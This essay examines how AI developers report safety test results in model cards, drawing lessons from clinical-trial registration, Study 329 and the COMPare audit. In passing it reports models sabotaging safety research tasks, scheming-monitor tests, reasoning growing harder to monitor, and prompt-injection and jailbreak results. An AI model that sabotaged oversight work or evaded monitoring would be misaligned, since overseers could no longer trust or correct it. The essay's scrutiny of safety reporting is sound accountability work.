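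Developers do publish unflattering results voluntarily. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had done significantly worse than the model it replaced in simulated conversations about self-harm, although the company had not seen a similar decline among real users. A regulator that fined companies for low scores would discourage this candour and encourage easy tests. But a short list of required topics would help a company that reports such results, because a rival that withheld its self-harm score would have to leave a visible blank. This is a reason to penalise missing results more than bad ones, and it gives some support to a fixed list.

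### Critics of preregistration

Some scientists doubt that registering a plan does much good even when researchers follow it. Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, reject both the strong claim that it solves statistical problems, such as the false positives that come from running many tests, and the weaker claim that it makes researchers think harder about their theories and methods. They argue that a statistical test is informative only if the statistical model matches the underlying theory, and that a registered plan won't improve a poor match. They also see little reason to think that writing the plan will lead anyone to a better theory.

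In *the value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020), a post on his statistics blog, Andrew Gelman supports a similar argument by the psychologist Greg Francis. Francis asks what anyone would learn from a registered prediction that was only a guess, or even a coin flip. Gelman's example is a registered study of whether seeing inequality makes people less willing to support redistribution in public. The result went in the opposite direction from the prediction and was consistent with chance, but the study still presented it as real-world evidence of an effect.

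The criticism applies well to safety tests. In early 2025, OpenAI could have registered a plan to run its old test on harmful requests, followed it and reported 100% without learning how the model behaved in long, realistic conversations. Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science needs theory development before preregistration* compares explanations that work only on simple laboratory problems to a multiplier that can compute 2 × 50 but not 86 × 27. A model that refuses a blunt request but complies after ten friendly messages has much the same fault.

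Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, in his reply *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*, agrees with almost all of the critics' main arguments but not with their conclusion. He says researchers with perfect theories would have little freedom in how to analyse their data, but in practice researchers have plenty and are prone to bias, and even astrophysicists need a barrier between the analyst and the data. SIPS's conference talk *Even those with strong theories should preregister their studies* (2025) adds that other people often lack the time or skill to work out what a theory predicts, so a prediction on record helps them recognise a strong theory.

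Odd Erik Gundersen, an AI researcher, considered the case against registered reports, a stricter form of registration in which a journal reviews the plan before the study begins. He accepted that they slow research and suit only studies that test a definite hypothesis, which must first come from exploratory work. He still concluded that he could not make a case against them.

For model cards, each side seems to be right about a different kind of claim. "Model B gave fewer unsafe answers than Model A to these 4,000 prompts" needs no deep theory to support it, and registration protects against a developer reporting only the best of ten runs, at least if the developer hasn't tried the test privately beforehand. "Model B is safer for the public" depends on whether the prompts resemble the situations in which people are harmed. Registration can't establish that, and developers need the freedom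 to improve their tests as they learn more about those situations.

### Running the old and new tests side by side

A simple compromise would let developers replace any test, as long as they publish results from both the old and new tests for at least one release. OpenAI did roughly this in the summer of 2025, so its figures show how well such a rule might work.

Having scores on both tests for the same models doesn't make it possible to convert old scores into new ones. On violent wrongdoing, o4-mini and GPT-4o both scored 100% on the old test but 84.5% and 63.3%, respectively, on the new one. Another model that scored 100% on the old test could score within or outside that range on the new one. Once a test is saturated, its scores no longer contain the information needed for conversion.

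Running the new test on older models works better, which is why it was useful that OpenAI included GPT-4o in August 2025. San Joaquin and colleagues note that running a new test on an old model is fairly quick and cheap, since the developer doesn't have to retrain the model. The developer does need to keep the old models available and unchanged.

Such a comparison can still favour the new model if the developer built the test from the old model's mistakes. Suppose two models are given the same 1,000 requests and each answers ten unsafely, with no overlap between the two sets of ten. On a test made from the old model's ten failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 100%, although they are equally safe overall. Similarly, OpenAI says in the Astra card that older models' low scores on one jailbreak test are expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. Adding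 a sample of ordinary conversations, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5, would make the comparison fairer.

Running the old test after the overlap ends is also useful, because a test that models nearly always pass is very good at showing deterioration, even though it can't show much improvement. If a model's score on 1,000 prompts falls from 99.5% to 97%, the drop is more than four standard errors and almost certainly real. A fall from 80% to 77.5% on a harder test of the same size is only about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance.

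In OpenAI's GPT-5.1 card, both GPT-5.1 models and GPT-5 Thinking scored about 97% on an older jailbreak test, but the August version of GPT-5 Instant scored 68.3%. OpenAI later replaced that test with a harder one, but it has kept some old attacks. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company checked Astra against both new jailbreaks and ones found in earlier rounds of testing. A developer could report checks against old attacks in one line of an appendix and move them to the summary if a score fell by more than a preset amount.

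The overlap rule would also have to cover small changes to a test that keeps its name. Suppose OpenAI had changed the nonviolent wrongdoing test before the March 2026 card. Under the rule, it would have run GPT-5.1 Instant on both versions and printed both scores, so readers could see how much of the drop from 85.3% to 65.6% came from the change to the test. OpenAI came close to doing this for Astra in September 2026. After updating some of its alignment tests, it added a note to the card and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

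Developers should be able to drop a broken test without reporting it alongside its replacement for a time. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI stopped using a test of whether monitors could detect scheming, because the monitor and the grader were checking for different things. Another round of scores would only have confused readers, so an explanation was enough.

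## How selective the safety figures in current model cards are

Outsiders can't calculate what share of a developer's safety results are public, because model cards don't list unreported tests. But they can count what the cards contain and compare each card with the previous one. This can provide evidence of three faults: omitting a result or detail that readers need (non-reporting), changing a test without telling readers (undeclared change), and describing results more favourably than the figures allow (spin).

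### Missing results and details

The largest count, *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), covers launch announcements. It recorded every benchmark that 11 leading developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks it found, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of a single model. Someone comparing two developers' announcements would often find few tests in common. Twenty-seven announcements highlighted no benchmarks.

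Developers also described the same benchmark as measuring different abilities, sometimes in two announcements by the same company. Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress. That describes the effect fairly, but the counts also have innocent explanations. Some of the 139 models produce images or audio, which need their own tests, and new benchmarks appear all the time.

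The study also contains little information about safety. It deliberately excludes model cards, and none of the 15 most popular benchmarks measures how a model handles harmful requests. Most test mathematics, general knowledge or coding. Readers who want safety results therefore usually have to look in the model card.

Reuel and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 183 later sources, 152 of which came entirely from outsiders. The scores covered seven topics, including bias, sensitive content, uneven performance across groups, privacy and environmental costs. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time for bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and uneven performance more broadly and rigorously.

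Outsiders can't fill every gap, because only the developer knows where the training data came from, what training cost and who did the content moderation. Reuel and colleagues interviewed developers and learned that such disclosures often get low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a regulator. These interviews are some of the best evidence on why information is missing, and they suggest that developers may leave it out more often from neglect than from embarrassment.

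The scores measure whether a report covers a topic, so they can't show whether a developer ran a test and withheld the result. Reuel and colleagues also left joint testing with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute out of their counts, because most of it concerned dangers outside their seven topics, such as biological weapons. If a developer moved its testing effort from bias to biological weapons, the study would record the drop in bias testing but not the added work on biological weapons risks.

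*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* used the STREAM standard to score how three model cards from spring 2025 reported tests related to biological and chemical weapons. The cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the most detailed of their time. Two analysts independently scored most of the tests, the whole team of three settled disagreements, and the companies could object before the scores became final.

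Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one card, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. No card gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Even the best-reported test in each card at least partly met only 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4, and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

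These scores need careful interpretation. The researchers had helped write STREAM, and it came out after all three cards, so the companies weren't breaking any rule they had accepted. Three cards are also a small sample. The researchers' impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time. Both this and the decline that Reuel and colleagues found can be true, since the two studies cover different subjects.

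Some of the gaps could change a reader's view of the danger. Google DeepMind showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models on six tests, but gave no scores for human experts. The researchers added those scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. A reader who learns only that the model is a bit better than the last one may worry less than a reader who learns that it can match experts at troubleshooting work with viruses.

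A test's format can also hide a change in capability. The o3 card includes a virology test in which the model picks the one correct answer from a list, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must find all the correct answers. In that format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, which suggests a clear rise in a potentially dangerous ability that the 59% scores don't show. The easier format had probably stopped distinguishing between good models. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI's use of the easier format isn't evidence that it avoided the harder one.

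### Comparing one card with the next

*COMPare* could check published trials against their registered plans. Model cards have no registered plans, so each card has to be checked against the previous one instead. The table below compares the chapters on harmful requests in two pairs of cards from 2026. The first pair is Anthropic's June card for Mythos 5 and its September card for Mythos 5.1. The second is OpenAI's July *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and its September card for GPT-6 Astra. The flagship GPT-5.6 model is called Sol.

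The counts treat harmful and harmless requests as separate tests, and likewise single messages and whole conversations. They cover only tests with published scores.

| Tests on harmful requests and related topics | Anthropic, June to September | OpenAI, July to September |
|---|---|---|
| In the earlier chapter | 15 | 3 |
| Kept, with no sign of a change | 12 | 0 |
| Changed | 3 | 2 |
| Absent from the later chapter | 0 | 1 |
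| Added | 1 | 4 |
| Changes, absences and additions that the developer pointed out | 3 of 4 | 0 of 7 |

Two pairs of cards are too few to show how developers behave in general, and another reader might group the tests differently. OpenAI's total is lower partly because one of its benchmarks covers eight types of harm.

Anthropic explained its biggest change well. It replaced a set of simulated conversations about influence operations with 16 scenarios, each used to generate ten conversations. It said what the new set covers that the old one didn't, and warned that partial help with a harmful goal now counts as a failure. It also mentioned an update to the software behind BBQ, the test of social bias, but didn't say what the update involved.

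The added test is a set of conversations about elections. In June, Anthropic described early trials of it and called formalising it a priority for future releases. By September, Anthropic was publishing scores of 90% for Mythos 5.1 and 93% for Mythos 5. The June statement worked like a very small preregistration, because a reader would have noticed if the test had never appeared.

The change that Anthropic didn't point out is harmless. Its June results for political even-handedness came only from models with the claude.ai system prompt, and its September results also include models without one. Its treatment of an unscored test, which uses "ambiguous context" prompts to probe borderline requests, is more puzzling. Anthropic discussed findings from these prompts in June. In September, it again listed such prompts among its tests but didn't identify any finding as coming from them.

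A difference in test settings could also mislead a careful reader. Anthropic says it tested Fable 5 in June with its classifiers switched on, and Fable 5.1 in September without the extra safeguards it uses in production. But the September table lists the two models together and gives Fable 5 the same API score as in June. Mythos 5, which Anthropic tested without those safeguards, is the better comparison for Fable 5.1.

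OpenAI pointed out none of the seven differences in its chapter. Four of them are welcome additions to Astra's chapter: results on unnecessary refusals, conversations in which harmful intent emerges gradually, users under 18, and tasks where the model takes actions. A reader could not tell that these were new to the chapter without checking the July card.

Both of the changed tests have a new metric. In July, OpenAI counted the answers that were "not unsafe", and in September it reported a "safe completion rate". For the main benchmark, the new definition covers the model's actions as well as its answers. OpenAI doesn't say whether this affected any scores. It gives a general warning that measurement details change over time, but readers can't tell from this how many tests changed.

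The more important omission from Astra's chapter on harmful requests is an estimate of what ordinary users would encounter. OpenAI made one for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. It took real conversations that users had held with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer for each, and counted how many of the new answers broke its policies. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 would violate the harassment policy. This was the only estimate of its kind in the GPT-5.6 Sol chapter, since OpenAI builds its main benchmark from difficult cases. Astra's chapter doesn't explain why the estimate is missing.

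In July, readers still couldn't check how accurate such estimates were. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in the model's card, and by then it had real usage data to compare them with. But it had changed its method so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. It disclosed this and promised to prioritize such checks.

Elsewhere in the Astra card, OpenAI did announce that it was dropping two sets of prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. It said recent models had "saturated" them. The July scores support this for one set, Connectors, where GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack. On the other set, which covers search and function calls, OpenAI had reported only 91.0% for Sol and 89.7% for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Astra may have scored close to 100% on it, but OpenAI didn't publish the score.

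### Old scores that change

A developer can also affect a comparison by changing the older model's score. OpenAI published results for GPT-5.5 in both that model's card and the GPT-5.6 card, and several differ. The table gives the share of safe answers, except in the last row, which gives the share of attacks resisted.

| Test | GPT-5.5, in its own card | GPT-5.5, in the GPT-5.6 card | GPT-5.6 Sol |
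|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 95.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Violence, later renamed gore | 84.6% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Sexual content | 92.5% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 94.1% | 93.8% | 97.3% |
| Extremism | 92.5% | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| Prompt injection (Connectors) | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol does worse than GPT-5.5 on self-harm in the first set of figures and better in the second. On prompt injection, the blogger thezvi had pointed out in *GPT 5.5* that GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.6 card lists a perfect score for GPT-5.5 and does not mention the decline OpenAI had previously reported.

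The revisions don't consistently favour the new model. The lower figures for self-harm and gore make Sol look better by comparison, while the higher ones for sexual content and prompt injection make it look worse. One would expect this mix from routine retesting. OpenAI repeats its warning that older models' scores "may vary slightly", but GPT-5.5's rate of unsafe answers on self-harm doubled, from 4.1% to 8.3%.

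OpenAI also probably did not retest all the older models. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the scores on the first five tests are identical to three decimal places in the two cards, and fresh runs would almost certainly have changed some of them. If OpenAI changed a grader between the two cards, the table may compare scores from different graders.

The row for hateful content has a similar problem. OpenAI originally reported hate and harassment separately, and GPT-5.1 gave safe answers to 80.8% of the hate prompts and 70.6% of the harassment prompts. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says it has merged the two tests. A score that pooled both sets of prompts should fall between those figures, but GPT-5.1's score in the merged row is still 80.8%. The scores for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also match their old hate scores. OpenAI disclosed the merge, but readers can't tell whether it reprinted the old hate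 scores or kept the hate prompts and dropped the harassment ones.

Anthropic's cards contain revisions too. In June, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 on claude.ai responded harmlessly to 98.51% of harmful requests, and in September it reported 99.54%. In a note under the September table, it attributes such differences to "routine evaluation updates". But Fable 5's score without a system prompt was 96.94% both times, with the same margin of error. New test prompts or a new grader would probably have changed that score as well, so a revised system prompt or different safeguards seem more likely causes.

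Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% on claude.ai. Compared with the June figure, that would have looked like a cut of more than two-thirds in harmful responses, but the revised figure in the September table puts the two models level.

In *GPT-5.6*, a review of that model's card, thezvi complains that changes in method make many of the measurements incompatible with past cards, and wishes OpenAI and Anthropic would run their tests on each other's models. This would help in one respect, because a rival that ran the same test on two generations of a model would have less reason to favour the newer one.

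### Wording that flatters the results

The most direct accusation of spin comes from Simula, a Norwegian research institute. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a comparison of the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Researchers at Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) assessed the reporting but did not test the models.

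The CAISS researchers mainly criticize how Anthropic reported results that had worsened. Anthropic's card includes testing by the UK AI Security Institute, which found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The researchers also cite weaker protection against prompt injection and poorer handling of self-harm. They acknowledge that Anthropic disclosed all of this, but say it did so "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

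The executive summary of the June card supports part of this complaint, because it mentions only one of the three declines. Anthropic begins its paragraph on harmful requests by saying that the new models generally perform similarly to previous ones, but two sentences later it reports regressions on suicide and self-harm. It leaves out the sevenfold increase. On prompt injection, it highlights the best result yet on an outside benchmark.

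How much the sevenfold increase matters depends on the underlying rates, which Simula's summary doesn't give. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would be much less alarming than one from 10% to 70%.

Simula's CAISS researchers found regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 comparable to those in Anthropic's, and they describe the pattern as common to leading developers. They say Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' models and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions in training. But they also say that Anthropic has stopped disclosing some details about contamination, and that outsiders can't reproduce several of its strongest benchmark results. Some of those results depend on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use.

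Another criticism concerns a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling users. This appears to be the one that Anthropic changed two days after publishing the card, so that an older Opus model answers such requests instead. (Michael Riegler, who led the CAISS analysis, also worked on Reuel and colleagues' study, so the two sources are not fully independent.)

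Anthropic's September card allows a closer test because it gives margins of error for most of its scores. The table compares some of the company's descriptions of Mythos 5.1 with its own figures. Figures are for models without a system prompt unless otherwise noted.

| Subject | Anthropic's description | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Does the description fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, single messages | Undesirable responses "somewhat more often" than recent models | 2.9% harmful | 5.3% harmful | Yes, but it understates the size |
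| Disordered eating, single messages | "performed comparably" | 2.1% harmful | 4.3% harmful | No |
| Self-harm, whole conversations | "comparable overall performance" | 54% appropriate | 60% appropriate | Yes, the gap could be chance |
| Child safety, whole conversations | "within the margin of error" | 89% appropriate | 84% appropriate | Yes |
| Political even-handedness | "improved" | 94.9% | 98.3% | Yes |

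The result for disordered eating is the clearest case of spin. The rate of harmful responses doubled, and the 2.2-point increase is nearly twice its margin of error of about 1.2 points. If the two models were equally safe, a gap that large would occur by chance far less than once in a thousand tests. Anthropic seems to have known that performance had slipped, because earlier in the same chapter it names disordered eating as one reason for the new model's lower overall score. On claude.ai the problem almost disappears, with 99.43% of responses harmless for Fable 5.1 and 99.64% for Fable 5.

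The summary is also vague about whole conversations. Anthropic writes there that the new model performed about as well as Mythos 5 "with some differences". In the chapter, it reports that the model did worse on tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. It could have named those three areas in the summary in about the same number of words.

Anthropic also compares the models selectively in its text on self-harm conversations. It reports that the new model scored 60% without a system prompt, against 54% for Mythos 5, and that the new model's score rose to 94% on claude.ai. The text omits Fable 5's score of 100% on claude.ai, which is in the table. Both differences are small enough to be chance, but the text includes only the one that favours the new model.

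The choice of older models for comparison also affects how a new score looks. In June, Anthropic's table of self-harm conversations included Sonnet 4.6, at 74%, and Mythos Preview, at 70%. The September table omits both and lists Opus 5 at 69%, Sonnet 5 at 63%, Fable 5 at 58%, and Mythos 5 at 54%. The new model's 60% therefore looks like a small recovery, although it is still 14 points below Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had a good reason to list its current models, and it printed better scores for two of them. But if every card compares a model only with its recent predecessors, a slow decline could continue for years without looking serious in any one card.

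Launch announcements report even less. In its launch post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. The card's summary says the same but adds that Mythos 5 was slightly behind Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 was a sensible comparison for the announcement because most customers had been using it, but Anthropic left out the only unfavourable comparison with an earlier Claude model.

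OpenAI's wording is harder to check because the company publishes fewer margins of error. OpenAI wrote of GPT-5.5 that "for most categories, regressions are not statistically significant". This implies that at least one regression was significant, but OpenAI didn't say which.

The GPT-5.6 card reports that the new models performed similarly to earlier ones "with the exception of gore", where Sol scored 70.8% and the smaller models, Terra and Luna, scored about 60%. The card's opening list of the six most important points omits this exception, which seems reasonable because the list deals mainly with severe dangers such as cyberattacks.

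OpenAI should state how many prompts its gore test used, because readers now have to infer the number to estimate how reliable the scores are. All seven scores in the table are consistent with a test of 65 prompts (Sol's 70.8%, for example, is 46 out of 65), and no smaller number fits them all. If the test does have 65 prompts, the margin of error for Sol is about 11 points either way. Its drop from GPT-5.5's 80.0% could therefore be due to chance, though the larger drops for Terra and Luna probably are not.

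OpenAI claims that Astra performed "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol in all the safety evaluations. In the text of the chapter, OpenAI reports one decline, on hateful requests that combine text with images, and says it is not statistically significant. "On par" is a fair description if the test was large enough to detect a real decline. OpenAI also put bad news in the card's overview, where one of the seven points is that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

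### What outsiders still can't know

These studies and cards contain no evidence that a developer withheld a safety result because the score was bad. That is not very reassuring, because a published card would look the same whether or not a result had been withheld. The regressions that Anthropic and OpenAI publish are better evidence of good faith, though they show only that the companies don't hide every bad result.

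Outsiders also can't see how many attempts preceded a published figure, which is a particular problem for scores that depend on a system prompt. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic reviewed the model's conversations about self-harm, found that it sometimes described self-harm as a way of coping, and added an instruction to the claude.ai system prompt to discourage this. Anthropic then published a score of 94% for the model with a nearly final version of that prompt.

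Users benefit from this kind of repair. But if Anthropic tried several versions of the prompt on the same test conversations and kept the best, the 94% will be somewhat too high, just as the best of ten runs would be. Anthropic doesn't say how many versions it tried or whether the final score came from new conversations. The 60% that the model scored without a system prompt doesn't have this particular problem.

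OpenAI is more open about a related problem. In one set of jailbreak tests in the Astra card, half the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. A model that had only learned to resist familiar attacks would probably do worse on that half. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added an explanation of which alignment tests it had built after training the model.

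With a complete list of tests, including the version and number of runs for each, readers could answer several questions that these comparisons leave open. They could tell whether Anthropic had run its ambiguous prompts on Mythos 5.1 and found nothing worth reporting, and whether OpenAI had a score for Astra on the search and function-call attacks when it retired that test.

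## What registration and reporting checklists changed in clinical trials

Since 2000, outsiders have been able to compare published trials with the plans registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database. Researchers who do so find that the registered and published main outcomes differ in roughly a third of trials, even though leading journals require registration and have endorsed the CONSORT reporting checklist. Registration and checklists have still helped considerably, but much more with some faults than others.

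### Study 329

A trial of the antidepressant paroxetine, sold in the US as Paxil, shows how a paper could mislead readers who didn't have the trial's plan to compare it with. In the 1990s, SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline, ran Study 329, which gave 275 adolescents with major depression either paroxetine, an older antidepressant or a placebo. In 2001 the investigators reported in a child psychiatry journal that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective".

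The protocol named two primary outcomes and six secondary ones, and paroxetine did not significantly beat the placebo on any of the eight. Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008), in *Clinical trials and drug promotion*, used company documents from a lawsuit to trace what happened next. Four of the secondary outcomes disappeared, and four new outcomes took their place, all favourable to the drug. The paper's main results table then looked like this (the HAM-D and K-SADS-L are depression scales, and the CGI rates overall improvement):

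| Outcome in the published table | p-value against placebo | Status in the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| HAM-D score of 8 or less | 0.02 | Absent |
| Response: HAM-D score of 8 or less, or at least halved | 0.11 | Primary |
| Depressed mood item of the HAM-D | 0.001 | Absent |
| Depressed mood item of the K-SADS-L | 0.05 | Absent |
| CGI score of 1 or 2 | 0.02 | Absent |
| Depression scale of the K-SADS-L | 0.07 | Secondary |
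| Mean CGI score | 0.09 | Secondary |
| Change in total HAM-D score | 0.13 | Primary |

The figures are accurate, but the table did not mark which outcomes were primary. In the text, the investigators falsely claimed that paroxetine had outperformed the placebo on response, then gave the figures for the similar outcome in the table's first row. One defence of the paper was that readers could consult the table and decide for themselves. Some evidently did not, because reviewers of the literature were still calling the trial positive in 2007.

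The investigators later said they believed the drug worked and that the HAM-D was the wrong scale. They may have been sincere, but they had tested at least 27 outcomes to find four that favored the drug. We would expect a useless drug to differ significantly from the placebo on one or two of 27 outcomes by chance. Four is slightly more, but the four overlap, and two of them rate the same symptom.

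The paper also reported harms poorly. Eleven of the 93 patients on paroxetine had serious adverse events, against two of the 87 on placebo, and the investigators attributed only one of the eleven, a headache, to the drug. The label "emotional lability" covered suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Jureidini and colleagues counted at least eight patients on paroxetine who had harmed themselves or reported new suicidal thoughts, compared with one on placebo.

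Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, reanalysed the trial and found no benefit on any planned outcome. Average HAM-D scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. (Jureidini worked on both analyses and had been a paid expert for a law firm suing the company. Another member of the 2015 team had also testified against it.)

In 2012, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting Paxil for adolescents. The journal did not add its first warning to the Study 329 paper until September 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge has since dismissed a lawsuit that sought to force a retraction, as Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports.

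### From a small registry to a legal duty

The US Congress ordered a public trial registry in 1997 and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but the law covered few trials. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts that New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported its data on paroxetine in children. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) names three other drugs, for depression, epilepsy and related conditions, whose unfavourable data became public only when legal proceedings gave access to the companies' files.

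In 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring trial registration for publication in its member journals, which gave researchers a strong reason to register. In 2007, Congress extended the legal registration requirement to most drug and device trials beyond the earliest phase and required researchers to post results. Violations can bring fines of up to $10,000 a day and the loss of federal funding. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* states that researchers must currently register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date.

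*Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that the registered share of published trials rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* reports that 95% of COVID-19 drug trials were registered, but only 56% were registered before recruiting patients. Late registration is much less useful because the researchers may already have seen some of their data.

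### How often papers depart from their plans

In 2004, Chan and colleagues compared the protocols of about a hundred trials with the resulting papers. According to a summary by Jureidini and colleagues, the primary outcomes differed in 62% of the trials, and the papers reported only half of the outcomes on benefits and 35% of those on harms. Outcomes on benefits were more than twice as likely to be reported if they were statistically significant.

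In 2008, Turner and colleagues studied antidepressants using the trial results that companies had to submit to the US drug regulator, the FDA. Zou and colleagues report that in research of this kind, which also covers drugs for anxiety and psychosis, nearly all the positive trials were published. Of the trials with negative or unclear results, 80–90% were either left unpublished or published in a form that suggested success. Even a doctor who read every published paper would have had a badly distorted picture of the evidence.

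Most of those trials predate the journals' rule. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 later studies that had checked papers against registry entries. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. The results varied widely, partly because the studies used different methods and some covered only a few trials.

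The median discrepancy rate was higher, at 41%, in studies that looked only at outcomes registered before the trial began. The most likely explanation is that researchers who register late, or edit the entry later, can make it match the paper, so no discrepancy appears. Similarly, a developer that filed its plan for a model card after testing had started could have a cleaner record than one that filed early and then changed its plan.

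Many changes to registered outcomes favour a statistically significant result, though not all are self-serving. In the studies that Jones and colleagues could use, a median of half the changes favoured significance, but often nobody could tell whether a change did so. Prieto and colleagues cite higher figures from two other studies, 19 of 23 changes in one and 54 of 82 in the other. They describe another study of 389 trials, a third of which had changed a registered primary outcome. Those trials reported larger treatment effects on average than the rest.

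Reporting improved little during the pandemic. Of the COVID-19 trials that researchers could check, 49% had inconsistent primary outcomes, and only 15% of these disclosed the change. Only 14% of all the trials described harms adequately. Many of the reports first appeared as preprints, without peer review. The 78 that later appeared in journals showed no major improvement over their preprints on most items, so the journals' reviewers apparently had not caught the problem.

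Commercial interest does not seem to be the main cause of outcome switching. Of nine studies that compared industry-funded trials with others, eight found no significant difference in switching and one found less of it in industry trials. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) found switching in 10% of company-funded cancer drug trials and 22% of those with non-profit funding. Companies may plan their trials more carefully, although they may also leave more trials with unwelcome results unpublished. Academics switch outcomes too, so careless planning, habit and the wish for a publishable result probably explain much of the switching.

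### Sixty-seven trials in six weeks

*COMPare* tested whether journals would correct these discrepancies once someone pointed them out. Its team, based mainly at Oxford, checked every trial published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 in five leading medical journals, all on CONSORT's public list of endorsing journals. In line with CONSORT, the team counted a change as correct reporting if the trial's authors had declared it. For each trial with an undeclared discrepancy, the team wrote a short, standard letter for publication and posted its working online.

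Of the 67 trials, 58 needed a letter. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without labelling them as new.

| Journal | Trials | Trials with a public pre-trial protocol | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
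| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 86% | 96% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 54% | 82% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 13% | 71% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0% | 44% | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 0% | 25% | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 67 | 43% | 76% | 5.4 | 58 | 23 |

The journals that most often had public protocols also had the most accurate primary outcomes, perhaps because authors are more careful when readers can see the plan. But five journals are a very small sample, the *BMJ* figure covers only four outcomes, and secondary outcomes do not follow the pattern (the *New England Journal*'s figure was only 47%). Endorsing CONSORT wasn't enough to ensure accurate reporting, since CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsers.

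The editors of the *New England Journal* disputed even that, telling the *COMPare* team that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". They said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although the journal's trial reports included 63 undeclared new outcomes. They also said interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took the *COMPare* team between one and seven hours per trial.

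*JAMA*'s editors considered inaccurate registry entries the responsibility of the people who run the registries. *The Lancet* published most of the letters, after an average of 150 days, and left the trials' authors to reply. Its editors never said whether they thought the outcomes had been reported correctly. The *BMJ* published its two letters online and printed a correction to one trial. This was the only correction of misreported outcomes that resulted from the 58 letters.

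*Annals* offered the most serious defence. Its editors argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones, and that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship". They also complained that registry entries are often vague, outdated or wrong. The first point is true, but CONSORT already allows for it. The second has some merit. For one *Annals* trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, two in registries and one in a protocol. But the editors said they relied on protocols rather than registries, and none of the journal's five trials had a public protocol. The journal later began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, which its editors said they had already planned.

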